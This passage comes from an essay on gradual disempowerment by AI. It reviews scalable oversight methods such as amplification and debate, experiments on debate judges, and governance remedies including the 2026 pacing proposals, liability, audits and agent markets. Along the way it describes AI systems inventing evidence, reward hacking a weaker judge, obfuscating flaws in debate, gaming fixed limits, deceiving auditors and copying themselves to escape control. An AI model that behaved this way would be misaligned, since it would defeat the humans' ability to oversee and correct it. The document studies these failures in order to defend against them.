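The first row would show whether a bad objective can do harm without competition. The comparison between the second and fourth rows matters most, because both begin with the same systems and contracts. If crime stayed low in both, repairing the systems would be enough, and the problem would be better described as misalignment. It would be better described as structural if crime rose only when owners could change the systems, because competition would then have undone the repair. Real models might not behave as the table assumes, so the researchers would have to measure the results in every row.

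An owner might also change a repaired system out of greed, so the researchers should let the players vote on a rule that bans suppression for everyone. A trapped owner would vote for the rule and obey it, while a dishonest owner would vote against it or try to evade it. The researchers should also tell some owners exactly what their software does and leave others to find out. If most owners stopped the suppression as soon as they learned of it, even at the risk of losing their districts, the problem would be disobedient systems more than the market.

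The experiment would have to pay players enough that losing a district matters to them, and run for enough rounds that owners notice what their rivals are doing. It still couldn't show whether a loss of influence would be permanent, or how systems capable of resisting their owners would behave. The results might also show that the harm spreads only when flawed systems and competition are both present, in which case it would be meaningless to assign each a share of the harm.

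A further version could test whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Other players would be residents whose taxes fund the council, and the researchers would gradually reduce the residents' share of its revenue from 80 to 20 per cent while keeping total revenue the same. The council's players could buy accurate crime counts throughout for a small fee. If they stopped buying the counts as the residents' share fell, better measurement alone would not have protected the residents.

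## Could better oversight of AI systems prevent it?

The AI prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment learned to invent evidence because a false claim that swayed the juror earned the same reward as a true one. If a bad objective causes such behaviour, as the label "outer misalignment" implies, developers need a better objective. When a system learns from people's ratings of its work, scalable oversight aims to improve the objective by helping the raters judge that work more accurately. For example, an evaluator who can tell whether a system prevented burglaries or discouraged people from reporting them will stop rewarding it for discouraging reports.

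*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of the main oversight methods, motivated by a concern similar to the one in Part I. For example, a system that maximises reported satisfaction might manipulate users into giving high ratings.

People will probably need AI to help them check AI systems. In his talk on takeover, Christiano expected AI systems eventually to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, in good futures as well as bad ones. The difficulty is training trustworthy monitors when people can't fully check the monitors' work either.

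### Building up from tasks people can check

*Recursive reward modelling* starts with a task that a person can judge unaided and uses each trained system to help judge the next. In the city, a council inspector might proceed like this:

1. She trains an assistant to find every call in which a resident mentions a break-in, and rates its work by listening to some of the calls.
2. With this assistant's help, she trains another to compare the calls with the crime register and list what is missing.
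3. With both assistants' help, she rates the dispatch system on whether it makes the district safer, and it learns from those ratings.

The method relies on work being easier to judge than to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed it, gives the example of training a system to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, but assistants can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are all simpler tasks than writing a novel.

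The inspector has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out, because the new system may push any unjudged aspect in an arbitrary direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same problem with incomplete proxies. The 2018 proposal suggests having one system draw up the inspector's checklist and another look for omissions. It does not settle whether errors accumulate from one system to the next. If each were only 95 per cent as reliable as the one before, reliability would fall to about 60 per cent of its original level after ten steps. Training might instead dampen errors, for instance by using several assistants that look for one another's mistakes.

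*Iterated amplification* breaks questions into smaller ones. To judge whether a district has become safer, the inspector might ask whether hospitals treated fewer assault injuries, whether insurers paid for fewer burglaries, and whether callers found it harder to file a complaint. Copies of the current AI system answer these questions, and she combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. Its improved copies help her with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. At first the system's answers are useless and she does all the work. If everything goes well, the final system approximates what an enormous team of copies of her could work out together.

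The system has no separate score to maximise, because the inspector's way of splitting questions and combining answers defines a good answer. But if she never thinks to ask about the complaint form, the system may not learn to look at it.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions into simpler ones, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up messy real questions.

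### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting AI systems expose each other's mistakes. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, a claim they thought needed testing.

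They also gave a mathematical reason for optimism. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system may propose evidence x for H to check, H can settle questions in NP, many of which are thought to be too hard for it to answer alone. If an opponent may then reply with y, H can settle questions of this form:

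- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): for question q, there is a statement x that convinces H whatever the reply y.

Each further exchange adds another level. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about how many prime numbers there are below a billion. One states the total and how many are in the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A debate can be short because it follows only one line of disagreement.

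In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater committed to their answers in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the right answer won 88.9 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who applies the rules without error.

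### A debate about the crime figures

Suppose a security firm divides its effort as in the earlier example, with six units on prevention and four on suppressing reports, so that reported crime falls by 24 and actual crime by 8. The council asks two AI systems how much crime fell in the district. One, the defender, says 24 and cites the crime register. The other, the challenger, says the real fall was much smaller and that the firm talked many callers out of filing complaints.

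The defender replies that those callers changed their own minds. The challenger picks one call, in which a woman reported a burglary that was never entered in the register, and plays the forty seconds in which the firm's system tells her, before she has decided anything, that nothing will come of a complaint. The judge can understand the recording even if they know nothing about dispatch software.

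One call doesn't show how common the practice is, so the challenger has to state a number, say 300 discouraged callers in the year. The two sides can then narrow their disagreement to a month, a week and finally a single call, as with the primes. The judge can also check when the complaint form became longer and how many people abandoned it.

The judge can't check what nobody recorded. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Residents who have stopped calling leave no recording, so the debaters can only offer competing explanations for their silence. The council could send someone to ask them, but the debate can't replace that visit. The debate also can't settle how much camera surveillance residents should accept in return for fewer burglaries, because no recording contains the answer.

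A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw so well that neither side can find it. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime but have no practical way to find its factors. A debater who falsely claims that the number is prime can split the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which, and so loses. In the city, the defender could divide the dropped complaints into ten batches and claim that the firm handled every batch properly. The challenger might know from hospital records that one batch contains a serious assault, but not know which batch.

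*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. The prover (the defender) still splits the claim into parts, but the estimator (the challenger) no longer has to find the flaw and only gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

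If exactly one of the ten batches is bad and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 0.9 chance of being fine. The prover can pick a batch and say that 0.9 is too low. It gains 0.1 if the batch is fine, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can still say that the overall claim is false, because it is certain that one batch is bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that an honest estimator, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's, can win on average against a dishonest prover.

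The new rules sometimes reject sound arguments. An honest prover is sure to have a winning strategy only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε, where ρ measures the argument's stability. When two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any one of its thousand steps is wrong has a ρ of 1,000. The defender could therefore safely argue that the firm handled most complaints properly, but probably not that it handled all of them properly, even if it did.

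Stability also makes training practical. If a claim has ten parts at each of three levels, an opponent who guesses where the flaw is will find it in about one debate in 1,000, which is too rare to learn much from. Under the new rules with a ρ of 4, the number of debates needed grows roughly with 4³, or 64.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which is a reason for some caution about results this new.

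*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that debate can settle the output of a circuit with a million logic gates while the judge inspects at most about 23 bits of the transcript. But the prover-estimator work and a later protocol, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), both represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed yes or no to each question, whereas real people may change their answer if someone puts the question more cleverly.

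### What happens with real judges

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to Part I, because it tested whether debate keeps a proxy useful while a system optimizes it. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge saw the criticism before deciding.

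Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues considered the lasting accuracy more important than the small gain at the peak, because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

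The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by another team in which the critic did learn to win with spurious objections.

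Having a critic challenge an AI system's answers improves oversight only in some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. In three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with debate than when they heard only from the system that proposed the answer, mainly because they endorsed fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

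In theory every extra exchange makes debate more powerful, but Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism, with no measurable benefit from rebuttals. However, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they trained with an even weaker judge, so rebuttals may matter more in training than in a single decision.

Experiments with human judges have had both encouraging and discouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) collected decisions from 507 people across five experiments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, and about half began with a mistaken belief. Some judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single AI adviser that might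 be arguing for the false statement. AI models served as judges in separate tests.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

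Human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but guessing would be right half the time, so this is still a weak signal for training. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but AI judges showed no comparable improvement in most settings. Carro and colleagues therefore doubt that fully automated oversight is safe when the stakes are high.

In one test of oversight by debate, rhetorical tricks swayed the human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Training AI systems on such verdicts would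 reward them for using these tricks as well as for arguing truthfully.

The study's design may exaggerate the effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the trick. A trained opponent might expose it. The effect of each trick on its own was also too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

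All these tests involve a moderate gap between judge and debater, and oversight gets harder as the gap widens. Engels (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91 per cent against them. At that gap, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a game about backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Smaller gaps between each overseer and the system it oversees should help, but people would then have to trust a longer chain of overseers.

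### When oversight works but isn't enough

Even if researchers solve these problems, and any owner can buy a dispatch system that does honest work because its trainers could see what it was doing, owners may not want it. Irving and colleagues worried that systems trained by debate might be weaker than others, and that people would then be less likely to use them. Training can also be slower. In the mathematics experiment, only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and it learned in steps a quarter of the usual size. An owner who pays for the honest system would be back in the two-firm trap unless a rule required her rival to buy it too.

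The overseer may also work for the firm. A dishonest owner would benefit from good oversight, as she already does from intent alignment. She could ask two AI debaters which lawful script makes the most callers give up, and the judge she appoints would reward the better answer.

A reviewer who checks one action at a time can also approve every step towards a bad result. Suppose the firm makes forty changes to its complaint procedure in a year, each for a plausible reason and each lowering the number of reports by 1 per cent. The effect of any single change is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation in crime, but together they cut reports by a third. Irving and colleagues found a related weakness in debates about processes that involve chance, where a dishonest debater can make every step look plausible even though the final result is extremely improbable.

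A reviewer could catch the forty changes by considering them together, because one firm made them all. Some harms are not the work of a single firm. If employers across the city replace their staff with software, an honest review of each system might find that it does its job well. The share of the council's revenue that comes from wages would still fall, but that is a change in the city as a whole rather than a property of any system under review.

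People can also delegate oversight to AI. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepts that the user does a smaller and smaller share of the evaluation as the chain of assistants grows. An inspector who once listened to calls might end up approving a one-page summary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, adds that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them. Someone still has to be able and willing to act on what the monitors find.

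### Turning the tools on institutions

Researchers could reply that these limits come from using the tools only to examine AI systems. A debate can also be about a contract, a budget or a law. Christiano and colleagues had such questions in mind from the start, since their examples of tasks beyond human scale include making economic policy and designing a transit system.

The council could ask two debaters whether its contracts have made residents safer. It could also ask how much of its revenue will depend on residents' wages in ten years if it keeps approving systems at the present rate. Because these questions address the combined effect of many approvals, they largely answer the objection about harms that no single review covers. Irving and colleagues compared debate to legal argument, where experts explain unfamiliar matters to lay jurors. The groups in the table did better than individuals,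 which suggests a jury of residents might judge such a debate better than one official.

Institutions will be harder to judge than mathematics problems, though. In the experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure when a judge was wrong. The results of the council's revenue forecasts come too late to train on, as do the results of advice to the voter in Christiano's example. Debate would still be useful for claims people can check now, such as last year's tax receipts or the number of clerks the council has replaced.

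The reply is weaker against the other two objections. A council that wins elections on false crime figures and a firm that profits from them both have little reason to pay for this scrutiny. Residents could hire their own debaters, but those debaters would need the firm's recordings and the council's contracts, which the firm and the council could refuse to release.

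## Could rules and institutions prevent it?

A law could force the firm and the council to release the recordings and contracts that the residents' AI debaters need. A firm that released them voluntarily would expose its tricks while its rivals kept theirs hidden. Structural remedies avoid this problem by binding every competitor or by making bad behaviour less profitable for all of them.

Kulveit and colleagues want societies to limit the influence of AI systems and to measure and protect human influence. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

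### Limits that bind every competitor

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and now runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of his five principles is a speed limit that would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The wait would give human researchers time to study the model. It is also meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

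Suppose two companies would otherwise develop new models at the same speed. If only one waits 75 days with each generation, it could be up to 300 days behind after four generations. If the law makes both wait, neither gains on the other, but a foreign company outside the law could gain up to 300 days on both over the same period.

To address the last problem, Amodei proposes seeking safety agreements with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true for some years, but export controls only slow a rival down. Once the lead is gone, a limit on speed will last only if both countries accept it and each can check that the other is complying.

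### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The scrupulous owner in the two-firm game faces the same choice, because she loses business if she alone is honest.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that slowing down would at least be possible.

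In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. Over nine hours that day, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

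Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

By early December the accord was still voluntary, but it had deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, CNA, 2026). They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing these controls (*EUA*, Folha de Pernambuco, 2026). They may therefore have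 to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what an audit should check.

Anthropic also acted alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve its security and alignment work. The company is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The company also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because it had already disclosed a delay to investors in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

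A company can therefore show some restraint without waiting for its rivals, so competition does not trap it completely. But six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice, and Anthropic's February decision suggests that it would not make a large one alone.

Amodei hopes good practices can also spread without laws, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This relies on participation dependence, since AI companies compete for researchers they can't yet replace. The employees who signed the July statement have the same leverage, but they warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, which would shrink researchers' leverage too.

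None of these measures limits how many clerks a ministry may replace with existing models. Slower development helps against gradual disempowerment mainly by giving citizens time to secure lasting rules while governments still depend on citizens.

### Liability and audits

Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every safety regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doesn't think liability is enough on its own.

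Liability can deter suppression even if victims seldom win. Like the fine in the two-firm game, compensation only has to cost an owner more than 4 a year on average. If suppression costs residents 100 and the firm must compensate them in full when they win, a greater than 4 per cent chance of losing is enough. The residents still have to find out what happened and prove it, and the firm has to be able to pay.

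Liability also requires a wrongful act. If taxes on wages fall from 80 to 20 per cent of a government's revenue, citizens lose bargaining power, but they have nobody to sue if every employer acted lawfully and carefully. Lawsuits are therefore a much better remedy for false crime figures than for a government's reduced dependence on its citizens' participation.

Audits could uncover some of the evidence that residents need. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by the government or government-approved auditors, and wants authorities to be able to block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk is unacceptable. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify them so that a reluctant company can't game them. He also argues that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

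An auditor who depends on the firm for work has a reason to be lenient, and one who needs AI to understand a system may have to rent it from the company under audit. The council can reduce both problems by choosing and paying the auditors itself, having them use a competitor's model, and continuing its own crime counts on randomly chosen streets. The firm can prepare for a fixed checklist much more easily than for a surprise visit.

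### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. In politics, they suggest measuring how much courts, ministries and security forces rely on AI, and how complex laws have become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Nobody yet knows at what level any of these measures becomes dangerous.

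Rules and institutions are also proxies. Suppose a new law requires people to make at least half of the council's major decisions. The council could have one official approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day. The official would have 72 seconds for each, but the record would show that a human had made every decision.

Testing whether the official can change anything would be more informative. Airports test security staff by adding fake images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags. Similarly, an independent office could slip a few plainly bad recommendations into the official's queue and count how many she rejects. It could also check whether her rejections of real proposals take effect or whether the same proposals return the next week under another name.

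The council would have less reason to game these tests if its budget didn't depend on the results, but it could ignore results that had no consequences. A reasonable compromise is to publish the results and let a bad one trigger an investigation instead of an automatic penalty.

### Decisions reserved for people

Kulveit and colleagues also propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in some fields, and restrict how far AI systems can own assets or take part in markets. Sahoo would go further and reserve some important decisions for human deliberation to keep people in practice, even if they don't decide better than machines. He would also protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems and restrict companies' political spending, though he accepts that all this would be inefficient.

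The cost depends on how much work people keep. Suppose human patrols cost three times as much as automated ones. If the city keeps human patrols in one district out of ten, its policing bill is 20 per cent higher than under full automation. If policing is a tenth of the council's budget, total spending rises by only 2 per cent. In return, the city keeps people who know how to run patrols, and it can compare their district with the others. If burglaries are similar everywhere but residents report far fewer of them in the automated districts, the council has a reason to investigate.

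An army may be unable to keep a rule that a human officer must approve each shot, because a faster enemy could win while the officer is still deciding. Competition between states therefore puts the most pressure on human control in the military, where losing it matters most because soldiers who can refuse orders are one of the last checks on a government.

Many other decisions can wait, since a city loses little if people take a week to pass a budget, change a police contract or dismiss an official. The power to dismiss is particularly useful because people can exercise it without understanding every decision a system makes. The human-run district makes that power credible, because a council can hardly dismiss its AI contractors if it has no other way to police the city.

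### Spreading income and ownership

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on revenue from AI to support people and subsidise human work in key sectors. They acknowledge that people who live on such payments would depend on the state. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Alaskans could still vote against politicians who cut the dividend, but they had no enforceable right to the money.

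A different design would let people withhold money as well as receive it. In 2011 Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, proposed that governments in oil-producing countries pay oil revenue to their citizens and then tax part of it back.

In the imaginary state described earlier, AI companies provide 160 of the government's 200 in revenue. If the law required that 160 to go to citizens first, the government would have to ask them for the money it needed. They could refuse, as they could when most revenue came from their wages.

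This restores only some of citizens' leverage. A strike would still achieve little, and a government with an automated police force might keep the 160. Citizens would need to secure the arrangement early, just as Norway had courts and elections before it had oil money. The arrangement also doesn't help countries that have no AI companies to tax.

### Markets designed for AI agents

Some researchers want to build safeguards into the markets where AI agents trade. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that human-level AI will first appear as a network of specialised agents that divide up work and buy one another's services. No single developer could test such a network before its release, and it might become generally capable without anyone noticing.

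The proposal has four layers: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. Under the market rules, each agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, it deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents also pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent pays a high fee if it fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant, because this makes searching harder for everyone. If trading suddenly accelerates, automatic circuit breakers slow or stop it.

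Tomašev and colleagues recognise that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could drive out careful ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. But in the city the customer is the council, which may not pay extra for an honest dispatch agent if it wants low crime figures. Insurers could charge higher premiums for risky agents, but only for risks they can detect.

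*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, focuses on the boundary between the agents' markets and the human economy. It calls a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy" and uses "permeability" to mean how much events on one side of the boundary can affect the other. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often have to set limits in advance. For example, the security firms' agents might trade patrol hours all day, but only one final schedule would take effect each evening, after an officer had approved it.

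The boundary can't be completely closed, because a market that never affects the outside world is useless. Tomašev and colleagues point out that every useful channel could also let harm through, and that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check what passes through. They recommend starting with small, controllable markets to find out which designs work.

The four layers also back one another up only if they usually miss different harmful acts. Suppose each layer misses one harmful act in ten. If the misses are unrelated, about one act in 10,000 gets past all four. But the layers may rely on the same AI model to recognise harm. If that model can't detect one type of harm, and that type makes up 5 per cent of harmful acts, at least 500 acts in 10,000 get through. Regulators who use AI from only one company face the same danger.

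Whoever runs the central registers and circuit breakers would also have great power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could take control of these systems. They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so they recommend hidden limits that change. They acknowledge that many of their measures are not fully developed.

Even if its rules and institutions all worked, such a market could be honest and stable and still employ almost no people. The rules would make owners answerable for what their agents do, but they would not give those owners or the government a new reason to need other people.

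### Which remedies also help against misaligned systems?

Several of these remedies would be useful even if the systems' own aims were the main cause of the problem.

| Remedy | If competition between obedient systems is the cause | If the systems' own aims are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting periods for new models | Citizens have more time to secure lasting rules. | Researchers have more time to find and correct bad aims. |
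| Independent audits | Auditors can expose harmful practices that owners chose. | Auditors can find misbehaviour, unless the system deceives them. |
| Liability | Owners have to pay for some of the harm they cause. | Developers have a reason to fix their systems, but nobody can collect damages after a takeover. |
| Limits on AI ownership and authority | Companies and ministries continue to need people. | Systems that seek influence have fewer resources. |
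| Human-run services alongside automated ones | People keep their skills and some bargaining power. | People can switch systems off without losing the service. |
| Shared income from AI | People can live without wages and may gain some leverage over the government. | It helps little, because a system that takes control can stop the payments. |

The human-run district is perhaps the most robust of these remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to know why a system is behaving badly. If the council finds that complaints are disappearing, it can expand the human patrols first and investigate afterwards. But because humans run only one district in ten, the council would need months or years to train enough people to take over the other nine.

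Most of the other remedies assume that AI systems will still obey a valid order to stop. A waiting period applies to the company that wants to use a new model, so it wouldn't stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere. The threat of losing a bond can't deter an agent that controls the records of who has broken the rules. Governments would therefore need to introduce these limits while the systems are still too weak to evade them.
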